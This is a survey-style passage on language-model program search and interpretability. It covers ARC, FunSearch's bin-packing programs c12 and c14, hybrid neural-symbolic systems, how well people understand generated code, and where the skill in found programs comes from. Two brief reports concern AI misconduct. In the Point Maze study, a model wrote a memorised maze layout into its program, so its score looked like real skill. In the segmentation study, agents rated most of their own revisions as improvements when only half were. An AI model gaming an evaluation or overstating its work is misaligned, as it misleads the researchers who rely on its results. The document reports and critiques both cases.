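The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) lets researchers compare the two approaches on equal terms. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The puzzles suit program search because a computer can run a candidate program on the example pairs and check whether it reproduces them.

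In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained two copies of one small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same invented puzzles. One copy wrote a Python program for each puzzle, and the other produced the answer grid directly. In their largest experiment, the program writer solved 38% of 400 test puzzles and the direct predictor solved 43%. A combined system used a program if any of up to 20,000 attempts fitted the puzzle's examples, and the direct answer otherwise. It solved 56.75%, close to the 60.2% that an average person solves.

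The copy trained to write programs and the copy trained to predict answers directly were good at different puzzles. When Li and colleagues retrained them from different random starts, the program writers solved much the same puzzles as one another, and so did the direct predictors. The program writers did better at counting and at combining several steps, while the direct predictors did better at judgments such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. A program can judge a clean rectangle by comparing its width with its height, but a ragged shape requires choosing a definition of "horizontal", and a definition that fits three examples may fail on the fourth. About 9% of the programs that fitted all the examples gave a wrong answer on the new grid.

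*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that year's public competition, describes the same split. The best entries that used only one kind of method scored about 40%, and all the top scores came from entries that combined both.

Later systems mostly improve a solution over many rounds, as program search does. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call this a refinement loop and note that it can refine things other than code. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, by further adjusting a network's weights for each puzzle. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters, solved 45% of the original puzzles without producing a readable rule.

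Other systems do refine programs. Eric Pang's writes them in Python. Jeremy Berman's writes them as plain English instructions, which anyone can read but only a language model can carry out, so they don't replace the neural network. In early 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reported a system in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 all write programs and an evaluator chooses the answer. It solved 94.5% of the original puzzles at $11.40 each, and 72.9% of ARC-AGI-2 at $38.90 each.

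Even a perfect score of this kind would move very little of the networks' ability into code, because each program solves only one puzzle and a language model has to write another for the next. The general skill of working out an unfamiliar rule stays in the networks.

### The network perceives and the code decides

Since networks are better at perception and code at exact steps, many systems use both. A network turns the raw input into named facts, and a program decides what to do with them. The robots in "Code as Policies" already worked this way, using a network to locate the blocks and code to move them.

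More recent versions replace the specialised network with a general one. Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, use a vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, for perception, and build a program that reasons about its output. *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners* takes a similar approach to classification. Prompts to a language model turn the input into concepts in plain language, and a program of decision rules combines them. The system starts with no rules and builds the program piece by piece.

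Weng suggests a similar split for robots. Small networks would recognise objects and estimate where they are. Code would contain the rules, safety limits and ways of recovering from small mistakes, and a language model would study failures and revise the code. *Learning Beyond Gradients* does not test this proposal.

The advantage is that a person can inspect the facts the network passes to the code. Suppose a warehouse program rejects any parcel that a network labels "torn" or "wet", and it rejects a good one. A clerk can see whether the network labeled a dry box "wet" or the label was right and the rule was too strict. If the rule was wrong, a programmer can change one line. If the label was wrong, a programmer can retrain the network, replace it or add a rule that works around the error, but nobody can say why the network labeled the dry box "wet".

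Small errors in perception also add up. If a program needs five facts about a picture and the network gets each right 95% of the time, all five will be right only about 77% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Even flawless code can't raise that figure unless it can detect wrong facts.

The readable part may also contain very little of the skill. Ok and Lee repeated their CIFAR-10 test with DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, which sorted patches of pictures into 256 kinds before the hand-written part took over. Claude looked at five pictures containing each kind, named the objects in them, and wrote a table of how strongly each kind of patch indicates each class. The table has 2,570 numbers, a person can read it, and it classified 96.1% of pictures correctly. But a table trained in the ordinary way on 100 labelled pictures reached 95.8%. When Ok and Lee sorted patches by their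 raw pixels instead, Claude's table got 19.4%, so nearly all of the skill was in DINOv2.

Faults can also be harder to find in a hybrid than in a program written entirely in code. LeaPR's bird classifier had features that explicitly measured greenery, so its reliance on the background was easy to find. If a neural network had instead passed the label "land bird" or "water bird" to a readable program, the same reliance would have been in the network's weights.

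Another neural network can check the first one's work, but it may be a poor judge. Cao and colleagues had the agents review and revise their programs' masks on new scans. Across 2,107 changed masks, the agents rated the new version as better 91% of the time, but the Dice score had improved in only half. The reviews helped on the worst masks, where the errors were obvious. In a separate experiment, the agents saw the true Dice score after each revision, and the average rose from 0.659 to 0.790, above nnU-Net's 0.765 on the same scans. Computing that score requires an expert's mask of the same scan, which a hospital would not have for a new patient.

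## Can people understand the programs that are found?

A program can be hard to understand even if it contains no neural network. LeaPR's predictors are plain code, but that code can reach 50,000 lines. FunSearch's programs are much shorter, and *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes them as tending to be interpretable. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) tested that description on online bin packing, the problem of putting items into bins as they arrive. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, they report that they could understand one of FunSearch's two best packing programs from its code, but not the other, although it is only a few lines long.

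Part of the disagreement is about the word "interpretable". The FunSearch researchers meant that their programs are clearly easier to read and understand than a list of numbers, which is an easy standard to meet when the list has thousands of entries. Herrmann and Pallez use a stricter definition, under which a user must be able to predict a method's results correctly and efficiently. They ask whether anyone could have predicted from the bin-packing code alone that it would beat best fit, the standard rule of putting each item in the bin where it leaves the least room.

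Both programs beat best fit on the kind of data FunSearch used to develop them. On the largest of four standard test sets, best fit needed 4.94% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's program needed 2.47% more. With 100,000 items from a different distribution, best fit needed 3.79% more and FunSearch's program needed 0.03% more.

### c12, a list of scores

In the standard test sets, bins hold 150 units and item sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely. FunSearch's program for these sets, c12, scores each bin by the room that would be left after adding the item. The item goes into the bin with the highest score, and an empty bin is always available.

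| Room left in the bin | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of 60 arrives when one open bin has 66 units free and another has 75. The item would leave 6 units free in the first bin, which scores 1, and 15 in the second, which scores 0.97. It would leave 90 in a new bin, which scores 0.99. So c12 puts the item in the first bin. If only the second bin were open, c12 would start a new bin, whereas best fit would use the open one.

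No item is smaller than 20, so if the 60 goes into the bin with 75 free, the last 15 units, a tenth of the bin, will stay empty. c12 starts a new bin instead and keeps that space for a better fit, such as an item of 70, or a 35 followed by a 38. Opening the extra bin helps only if enough items are still to come. With fewer than 90 items, Herrmann and Pallez found that best fit did better on average. With 500, c12 used about 2% fewer bins.

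A reader can misunderstand even this program. The scores from 0.9 to 0.98 never affect a decision, although their step-by-step rise looks like careful weighting. An empty bin has at least 50 units left after taking any item, so it always gets a higher score, 0.99. Herrmann and Pallez could therefore reduce c12 to one sentence: use the fullest bin that would have no more than about 7 units left, and otherwise the first bin that would have more than 21. Their version used exactly as many bins as c12 in 68.8% of tests and never differed by more than one bin.

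Anyone who understands the rule can also predict where it will fail. If every item had size 10, c12 would stop filling each bin at 120 units, because one more item would leave 20 units free, and c12 avoids leaving 8 to 21. Each bin would hold 12 items instead of 15, so c12 would need 25% more bins than best fit.

### c14, where reading stops

FunSearch's other problem has bins of 100 units and items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution, here a bell-like curve centred on about 40. Many real scheduling problems resemble it. The program for this problem, c14, begins with a formula. Let s be the size of the item, b the room free in a bin, and c the most room free in any bin:

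score = (b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³

Next, c14 makes the score negative for every bin that the item would not fill exactly. Herrmann and Pallez could follow the program up to this point: it fills a bin exactly if it can, and otherwise opens a new one. Then comes this line:

```
score[1:] -= score[:-1]
```

The line takes each bin's score and subtracts the score of the bin just before it in the list. The neighbouring bin has no bearing on how well the item fits. Suppose an item of 50 arrives when one bin has 55 units free and another has 80. These are the final scores for the two possible orders of the open bins:

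| Order in the list | Bin with 55 free | Bin with 80 free | New bin | c14's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55, 80, new | −41.7 | 31.1 | 6.5 | the bin with 80 free |
| 80, 55, new | −31.1 | −10.6 | 37.7 | a new bin |

Swapping two bins in the list changes where the item goes. A patient person can work through the arithmetic for one item, but doing so gives little idea of how c14 will place the next thousand.

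The formula in c14 favours a bin that is nearly empty or that comes after a fairly full one, so Herrmann and Pallez compared c14, item by item, with worst fit, which always uses the emptiest open bin. Over 50,000 items, the two rules mostly chose the same bin when both used an open one, but c14 often opened a new bin when worst fit did not. In those cases, worst fit's choice would usually have left less than about 20 units of room in the bin.

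From this, Herrmann and Pallez wrote a description of c14. In this description, c14 fills a bin exactly if it can. Otherwise it puts the item in the emptiest open bin if that would leave more than 20 units free, and opens a new bin if not. The number 20 appears nowhere in the code. The description is only approximate. For both orders in the table, it would put the item in the bin with 80 units free, but c14 does so in only one. They needed several rounds of experiments to get this far, and they think a complete black box would have required the same work.

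### Two thresholds in place of a formula

Both programs avoid leaving gaps that are too small to use but large enough to waste significant space. Herrmann and Pallez turned this into a rule with two numbers, *a* and *b*. If the item would leave at most *a* units free in some open bin, it goes into the fullest such bin. Otherwise it goes into a bin where it would leave at least *b* units free, chosen by an ordinary rule such as first fit or worst fit. If no bin qualifies, the item goes into a new one.

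| Item sizes | a | b | Improvement on best fit | Improvement on FunSearch's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 100, equally likely | 5 | 24 | 2.71% | 0.71% (c12) |
| Weibull | 1 | 21 | 3.39% | 0.12% (c14) |

A margin of 0.12% is about one bin in 800, so the rule and c14 are practically tied. The rule's advantage is that both its numbers have a meaning. Somebody who knows the smallest item will be 30 instead of 20 can guess which way to move b, but nobody could make the equivalent change to c14. Several pairs of thresholds did about equally well, and the researchers could find good ones in minutes on a laptop, whereas FunSearch needs about a million samples from a language model.

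The rule also beat best fit and the searched programs on the other distributions that Herrmann and Pallez tried. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because they chose new thresholds for the rule each time but left c12 and c14 unchanged. Like c12, the rule is weak when there are few items.

### Away from the training data

*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) had already shown that c14 generalizes poorly. It compared five searched programs, including c12 and c14, with five human-designed rules on 6,064 packing problems from 12 collections. Best fit came first overall and on all but two collections, and c12 came second overall. c14 came last on every collection. Its average excess over the minimum number of bins was almost 20 times that of best fit, and it matched or beat the other programs on only one problem.

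Sim and colleagues also tuned the constants in the searched programs, with 5,000 trials for most of them. c14 improved by less than 1% over the whole set of problems, and c12 got slightly worse. They conclude that the programs are too specialised for tuning to help. However, they tuned each program on the distribution it came from, so the experiment doesn't show whether new constants could adapt a program to a different distribution.

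The searched programs did better in another test, for which Sim and colleagues generated new problems with item sizes from 20 to 100, the range that c12 came from. Among the problems each program did not win, c12 came within 1% of the winner on 20%, another FunSearch program on 28%, best fit on 12% and c14 on none. So c12 tends to be stronger than best fit inside its range and weaker outside it, as a reader would expect from its list of scores.

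Two or three programs are too few to show whether readable rules generalise better. Also, c12 and c14 came from different training data, and the FunSearch program that reached 28% in this test did poorly on the 12 collections, although it is also short.

### A strict test and a head start

Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that they had an advantage over the FunSearch researchers because they already knew that some rule beats best fit on these items. Researchers usually don't know whether there is anything to find. They also accept that their study follows the process that the FunSearch researchers proposed, in which the search produces a program and experts examine it, notice something and use it. The cap-set symmetry was discovered in the same way.

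They argue that this doesn't make the programs interpretable, because the useful pattern came from watching what the programs did, not from reading their code. That seems right for c14 but less convincing for c12, since the numbers 7 and 21 both appear in its code, and the FunSearch researchers had themselves noticed that it uses a nearly full bin only when the fit is tight.

Requiring a reader to foresee how well a rule performs is also a severe test, which many rules written by people would fail. Best fit, for example, takes one sentence to state, yet a 1984 paper on how it and first fit behave with random items has the word "unexpected" in its title. A more reasonable test is whether a reader can foresee what the rule will do with the next item and describe its general behaviour. c12 passes this test, but c14 does not.

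By October 2025, 744 papers had cited the FunSearch paper, and 91 of those mentioned bin packing. Herrmann and Pallez found none that built on the heuristics themselves. Researchers ran new searches for better ones instead, which suggests that few people had learned a reusable idea from the code. Another possible explanation is a lack of interest in the problem, since Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier research on these particular item sizes and suspect that nobody thought them important.

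### Pressure toward short code

FunSearch slightly favours short programs, but brevity would be a poor guide to readability here, since c12 takes about 25 lines and c14 about six. Halstead effort, which Wang and colleagues used to select simple programs, is no better, because it cannot measure whether a bin's score wrongly depends on its neighbour's.

A search with no pressure to keep programs short tends to produce longer and longer code. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the programs that two search systems, LLaMEA and EoH, wrote for three kinds of problem. Code from LLaMEA grew steadily as the search went on. More complex programs tended to score higher at bin packing and at finding the lowest point of an unknown function, but simpler programs did better on the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities.

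These are only correlations. Later programs in a search are usually both longer and better, so longer programs could score higher without length being the cause. Still, the route-finding result suggests that limiting length need not hurt performance. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025), which describes a search for one component of an equation finder, provides more direct evidence. Its language models wrote overlong code that could stall the search, and controlling length improved both the results and the clarity of the programs.

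Leftover code can also make a program hard to understand. *Discovering Heuristics with Large Language Models (LLMs) for Mixed-Integer Programs* (2025) describes a searched rule for ordering jobs on a machine. Redundant lines could hide the rule's core logic, but the researchers could still recognise classic scheduling principles in it, much as Herrmann and Pallez recognised first fit inside c12. They suggest, among other things, deleting conditions that known theory makes unnecessary. This would work for c12's middle scores, which are provably useless, but not for c14's subtraction, which affects real decisions.

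### Measuring clarity without human readers

Tests with human readers are slow and expensive. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, propose two measurements that a computer can make instead. The time a program takes to make one decision stands in for the effort of working through that decision by hand. Its size in bytes stands in for the effort of reading all of it. The two measurements can differ greatly for the same program. A decision tree with thousands of branches takes a long time to read, but each decision follows only one path through it.

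Both measurements depend on how a programmer wrote the code. A line such as `policy.predict(s)` is equally short whether it uses three numbers or three million. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrite every program as plain Python, with each multiplication and comparison written out, which they call unfolding. Without unfolding, programs of the same type got almost the same measurements regardless of size. One unfolded program, which drives a car up a hill, calculates three weighted sums of the car's position and speed and takes the action with the largest sum.

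Kohler and colleagues used running speed and size to estimate how easy about 40,000 small policies were to understand. They had trained the policies to imitate larger neural networks on control problems, simulated robots and Atari games. Decision trees ran faster than small neural networks, which agrees with earlier studies in which people found trees easier to understand. But a small network could perform better than a tree with the same number of parameters, which fits an older argument that a compact network may be easier to understand than a very deep tree.

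No type of policy was best for every task. A small network gave the best compromise between clarity and score for landing a spacecraft, and a tree did for Pong. None of the small policies solved Seaquest, a game that gives the policy 180 numbers at every step. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how fast a good policy would run.

The measurements are useful for comparing thousands of programs, but Kohler and colleagues did not test whether readers could understand the programs. c14 would probably do well on both measurements because it is small and needs only a few operations per bin, but that would not show that people can understand it. Loops are also a problem because, when the number of rounds depends on the input, as in the Collatz program, the length of the unfolded code does too.

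### Explanations written by a model

A language model can also explain a program in words. *EvoSpeak* (2025) describes a system that explains the branching formulas that genetic programming produces, in the hope that people will trust and adopt them more readily.

The explanatory text that accompanies a program can be wrong. In the version of EoH's best packing heuristic that Herrmann and Pallez print, a comment says that one step penalises large bins. The step adds 0.8 to the score of a bin with more than four times the room that the item needs, and only 0.3 to the score of any other. Since the highest score wins, the step favours large bins. Rudin objects to explaining black boxes because an explanation that is sometimes wrong is hard to rely on. That objection applies here too, but here a reader can check the explanation against the code.

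People most need explanations during a search, when programs accumulate faster than anyone can read them. *EvoMaestro* interviewed eight engineers and students about the existing interface for the search system ShinkaEvolve. The participants had plenty of scores and code but couldn't tell what idea each program implemented. An experienced user who also advised the *EvoMaestro* team used to copy programs into ChatGPT and ask for an explanation.

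EvoMaestro, published in November 2026, draws all the programs in a run as a tree and groups them by the reasoning the model gave for each change. A chat assistant explains programs and attaches notes to particular lines. The user can suggest a change to one program, merge two, or ban one from further use.

The same experienced user, who is one of the paper's authors, spent about 16 hours over seven days using it on a problem about routing traffic in a computing cluster. He noticed that the best program took at most 20 of the 50 seconds allowed. He told the model to keep searching until just before the limit, and the score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. Merging the earlier best program with another that worked differently raised the score to 45,000, and the final score was 45,800. He wrote no code himself.

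Twelve other people compared EvoMaestro with ShinkaEvolve's interface. On average, they rated their understanding of the search at 6.2 out of 7 with EvoMaestro and 4.65 with ShinkaEvolve, and they reported less mental effort with EvoMaestro. The chat assistant got the highest rating of any feature. The understanding ratings measure how well people felt they understood the programs, so a fluent but mistaken explanation could also raise them. The researchers warn that users may miss errors in the model's explanations, especially outside their own field. The study used runs of 50 programs and the demonstration used about 200, both far fewer than a FunSearch run produces.

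### Code that nobody wrote

Users of program search depend on code they didn't write, and so do a growing number of programmers. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested how well 35 students, academics and professional developers understood such code. Each participant wrote one small piece of a Java program alone and another with a chatbot's help. For a third piece, they read only the description. They were then asked to find errors that the researchers had planted in their own two pieces and in a ready-made version of the third.

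| Code | Errors found | Time spent looking | Share of marked lines that were correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Produced with the chatbot | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

The chatbot cut the average writing time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15, which seems to outweigh the half a minute and few missed errors that came from the loss of understanding. But participants who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. They did not spend the time they saved on extra checking either. Ten participants admitted that they had only skimmed the generated code, and one said they were leaving the problem for their future self.

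People who use program search are probably most like the participants who had never seen the code, because the model writes and revises the code over many rounds without them. Those participants took about twice as long to find each error as they did in code from the chatbot. Each task had only a single method, and several participants expected the gap to widen with larger programs.

Oertel and colleagues review other recent experiments, most of which had similar results. In one with 54 students, those who built a website with a coding agent could answer far fewer questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. In another, GitHub's coding assistant helped 15 people work better on an existing program without improving their understanding of it. A third, with 21 people, found no major difference. All of these experiments were small, and none tested programs found by a search.

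In longer projects, not understanding generated code starts to matter when people have to change or repair it. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) describes students who accepted working code they did not understand and got stuck when they had to change it. One then found even the simplest syntax hard to follow. Professional teams that build coding agents report the same problem in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026). The agents wrote code faster than the developers could understand it, and the teams kept going because the code worked. When something broke, some of them gave the repair back to the AI, which kept the project moving but left them more dependent on the AI.

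*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out that a person can delegate a great deal to AI and still test, explain and maintain the result, while a single opaque part in a critical place can cause serious trouble. In packing software, c14's subtraction would be such a part. It works as long as the items keep the same mix of sizes, but when the mix changes, nobody can tell from the code what to adjust.

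## Where does the skill in the found program come from?

c14, FunSearch's opaque packing program, avoids leaving gaps too small to use, although nobody programmed it to. That skill could have come from four sources. People framed the problem and wrote the skeleton and the evaluator. The language model had trained on a huge amount of code and mathematics before the search began. The evaluator sorted good attempts from bad ones over many rounds. In many systems, an ordinary optimiser also tunes the numbers in each program. Of these, only what the language model learned before the search can count as skill transferred from a neural network.

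### What people supply before the search starts

The circle-packing script that broke ten records for $28 is useful for tracing where the skill comes from, because its log shows when each gain occurred. The task is to fit a given number of circles, of any sizes, into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. In each round, Claude Fable 5.1 writes a complete replacement for the best solver so far, and the script adopts it if it raises the total over 12 problem sizes.

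*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* reports that the simple solver its script started from broke all ten records at iteration 0, before the model had proposed anything. Fourteen rounds with the model then raised the total from 59.39 to 59.98, or 1%, and nearly all of that gain came from the first $5 of spending. The ten records rose by 2.59 altogether, so the model's rewrites account for less than a quarter of the improvement.

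The old records were also weak. The one for 102 circles was 5.055, lower than the 5.164 for 101 circles, so adding a tiny circle in a gap in the 101-circle packing would have beaten it. The script did not beat the record for 26 circles, a size that AlphaEvolve and several other systems had already worked on.

How people state a problem can matter more than how a system searches. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this on an inequality from Fourier analysis where a lower value is better. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions. Every system they tried, simple or elaborate, then reached 0.3482, a gain about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

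Hints in the prompt matter too. For circle packing, ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt includes suggestions such as mixing circle sizes and placing the larger ones near the centre. The system reached the best value it was known to find in all three runs with these hints, but in one of three with a bare description of the problem.

A bad hint can make the search's results worse. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tested several methods on a problem about sums and differences of sets of whole numbers. The starting code looked only at numbers below 250, while the best known sets contain numbers that may run into the millions. All the methods stalled at about 95% of AlphaEvolve's score. A run that used a different model, and had a note about what good sets look like instead of the starting code, reached 99%.

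### What the evaluator's feedback adds

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve's parts by running cut-down versions of it in a search for ways to multiply matrices. One version removed evolution by always giving the model the same starting program, so that nothing built on earlier successes. Others left out background on the problem, used only a small model, stopped the model from writing advice for its own prompts, or let it edit only one function instead of the whole file. Every version did clearly worse than the full system. On the kissing number problem, removing either the background or the evolution also made results worse. The white paper presents these results only as curves, so it is hard to say how much each part contributed.

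The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* compares the full FunSearch system with reduced versions of it. The task was to find a complete admissible set in 15 dimensions, a set of 3,003 vectors used to build large cap sets. The full system found it in two of five runs, and a version that showed the model one earlier program instead of two found it once. Versions without the skeleton, without separate islands, or without feedback from earlier programs never found it. Removing the skeleton or the feedback reduced performance the most.

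Feedback without a language model isn't enough either. When the researchers used random edits instead, the search went through more than 50 million programs and still ended at least 240 vectors short, even though they had adjusted the edits so that the search could reach FunSearch's best programs.

Most of c14's skill probably came from the feedback. FunSearch's prompts contain only earlier programs, so the model could learn almost nothing about the deliveries except which of two programs had packed them better.

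These tests show that building on earlier successes helps. They are weaker evidence for the elaborate machinery around it, because nobody had tuned the cut-down versions to be good simple methods. Gideoni and colleagues did compare an elaborate system, ShinkaEvolve, with two simple ones, giving each $20 per problem. Repeated sampling asks the model for a solution many times and keeps the best. Sequential sampling also shows the model some of its earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran without errors, whatever their scores. Higher is better in all four of these examples:

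| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Spreading points so that no three form a small triangle | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so the ranking could easily change. The kissing number problem is the clear exception to the success of simple methods. Finding a good arrangement of spheres takes many small improvements, and none of the $20 searches came close to AlphaEvolve, which probably had a much larger budget.

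Beck and colleagues tried a method between these extremes, called Hill Sampling. It keeps only the best program so far, requests up to 512 edits of it at once, and moves on to the best of those. On circle packing it clearly beat repeated sampling and slightly passed AlphaEvolve's result in under five hours, using a model with 20 billion parameters. On one of Erdős's problems, they tried adding archives of good programs, separate populations, measures to encourage variety, and the printed output of each program. None of these additions helped significantly, and most made the results worse.

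Adjusting the model's weights during the search raised the average score of the circle-packing programs but lowered the best score, which is the only one that matters. TTT-Discover, which also adjusts weights but uses a much larger model, still has a slightly better result on the Erdős problem.

Gains often come early in the search. Zheng, Ren and He (2026), in *Program Distillation*, had ten language models improve simple starting programs for 27 control tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. On average, the first successful change accounted for 68.7% of a run's total gain, and in nearly a third of the runs that improved, it accounted for all of it. This looks more like the result of one good proposal from the model than of gradual improvement through feedback. The runs were short, though, with about 13 valid attempts each, and a search with a million samples may behave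 differently.

### What the model already knew

Novikov and colleagues report that FunSearch gained nothing from larger language models, while AlphaEvolve improved with better ones. FunSearch probably didn't benefit because its prompts don't describe the problem, which gives a larger model little chance to use the extra mathematics it has learned.

The effect of a better model is easiest to see without search. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs for miniature versions of Atari games in a single reply. The models received the game's source code but could not run anything. On Asterix, GPT-5.2's program scored 30 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol's scored 301. No evaluator guided either program, so the tenfold gain must come from the model.

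Zheng and colleagues separated two jobs that one model usually does. They used GLM-5.3 throughout to run experiments and decide what to keep, and changed only the model that proposes programs. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model that proposed the programs | Doing both jobs | With GLM-5.3 running the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.718 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.686 | 0.705 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.582 | 0.642 |
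| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.443 | 0.646 |

They conclude that knowledge from the proposing model ends up in the program, and the right-hand column supports this. But skill at experimenting seems to matter at least as much. In the same table, Qwen trailed GLM by 0.275 when it both experimented and proposed programs, but by only 0.072 when it just proposed them.

A model can remember the answer to one task or know a general method that also works on tasks it has never seen. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill found both when they tested PromptPO, which matched or beat reinforcement learning on most of the tasks tested.

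The grid worlds were newly generated at random, so no solution could have been in the training data. The player crosses a 10-by-10 board from one corner to the other. Some squares are walls, some tend to hold the player in place, some tend to send the player back to the start and some end the game. The program receives a number for each type of square but not its meaning. Gemini 3 Pro's programs used standard planning algorithms with estimates of how the squares behave. If a square had let the player leave in 3 attempts out of 12, for example, the planner would estimate that leaving takes four steps and might choose a detour. On every board, the best program came from the first batch, before the model had received any feedback. The model contributed knowledge of planning, since it could not have known the boards.

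In Point Maze, where a ball has to roll through a maze to a goal, the language model wrote the layout of the default maze into its code. It had no internet access, but the layout appears in the software's public documentation. Judged only by its score, the program could have seemed good at exploring. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill found the layout when they checked the code for signs of copying, and they replaced the maze with a new one. A remembered layout is much easier to spot in code than in a network's weights.

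Other researchers try to block memory directly. *LLM-ACES*, a system for finding equations, includes a test that replaces the names of physical quantities with labels such as x₀ and x₁, so that the model can't recognise a famous equation from its vocabulary. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models to stop recalling one classic algorithm at a time, then gave each model a programming problem that needed the missing algorithm. Without hints, the models together recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms. Strassen's method for multiplying matrices was among the 9 that no model recovered. With step-by-step hints, two of the models recovered all 20 at least once. Letting a model review its own failed attempts raised its success rate but added no new algorithms.

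These models had between 4 and 12 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest ones. AlphaEvolve, which used larger models and a long search, had already found a scheme that uses fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

Recalling published work is not always enough to produce a good solution, either. *FrontierOR* (2026) tests models on large optimisation problems from published papers. Given only a paper's title, Claude Fable 5 showed signs of recalling the work in 103 cases, or 57%. But no model scored above 0.62 out of 1 for solution quality on the problems whose papers it seemed to recall.

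### Numbers from an ordinary optimiser

Language models are better at writing a program's structure than at guessing its constants. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) argues that relying on the model's guesses is an inefficient way to search for constants, and it adds a numerical optimiser to tune them. CogFunSearch and Magellan also have the model write the structure and a numerical optimiser set the constants.

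The skill in AlphaEvolve's matrix optimiser came from both the language model and plain computation. The starting program had two adjustable settings, each with a range from which the computer drew values, and the evolved program had 13. The model also lowered the range for the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, from 0.05–0.3 to 0.01–0.2. The model chose which settings to adjust and within what limits, and the computer drew the values and ran the optimiser with them.

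Changes to a program's structure seem to matter more than tuning its numbers. Zheng and colleagues sorted all the changes in their runs into those that altered the structure and those that altered only the numbers. About a third of each kind improved the program, but 12.8% of the structural changes each gave at least a quarter of the run's total gain, compared with 2.3% of the numerical ones. Once the structure is right, the numbers can be easy to find, as with the two-threshold rule for packing bins.

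### Copying a trained network into a program

In distillation, the skill comes from a network's weights. Researchers first train a network to do a task, then fit a program that imitates the network. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) measures success by distillation accuracy, the percentage of situations in which the program and the network choose the same action. The fitting procedure uses only the network's observations and actions, not its weights.

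The simplest approach is to record the network at work and fit a program to the recording. This tends to fail because the network rarely gets into bad situations, so the recording contains few examples of how to recover from them. When the program makes its first mistake, it ends up in a situation the recording doesn't cover. DAgger runs the program, records what the network would have done in each situation the program reached, adds these actions to the examples and fits the program again. Kohler and colleagues found that this worked better than fitting only to recordings of the network at work.

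VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, fits a decision tree in this way but gives more weight to the situations that matter most:

weight = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total reward the network predicts from situation s, and Q(s, a) is the total it predicts if it first takes action a. VIPER weights each situation by the gap between V(s) and the lowest Q(s, a). If a car is on an empty road, where the best action leads to 100 points and the worst to 98, the weight is 2. At the edge of a cliff, where the best action leads to 100 and the worst to 0, the weight is 100. A small tree can't copy everything the network does, so VIPER counts a mistake at the cliff 50 times as much as one on the empty road.

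Abhinav Verma and colleagues used a different approach at about the same time. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one of their methods searches a restricted language for a program that behaves like a fixed network. A later method alternates between improving a neural policy and finding the program closest to it.

A readable copy of a neural network can perform much worse than the original. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a decision tree with 100 possible outcomes chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test situations. An engineer could understand its first question, which is about how a particular piece of equipment is connected. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), which copy networks controlling a team of agents, need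 about 1,800 to 4,200 questions for each agent. A computer can check a tree of that size, but it is too long for a person to read easily. The small programs that Kohler and colleagues distilled nearly always matched their networks on simple control tasks, but on average they fell well short on simulated robots and Atari games.

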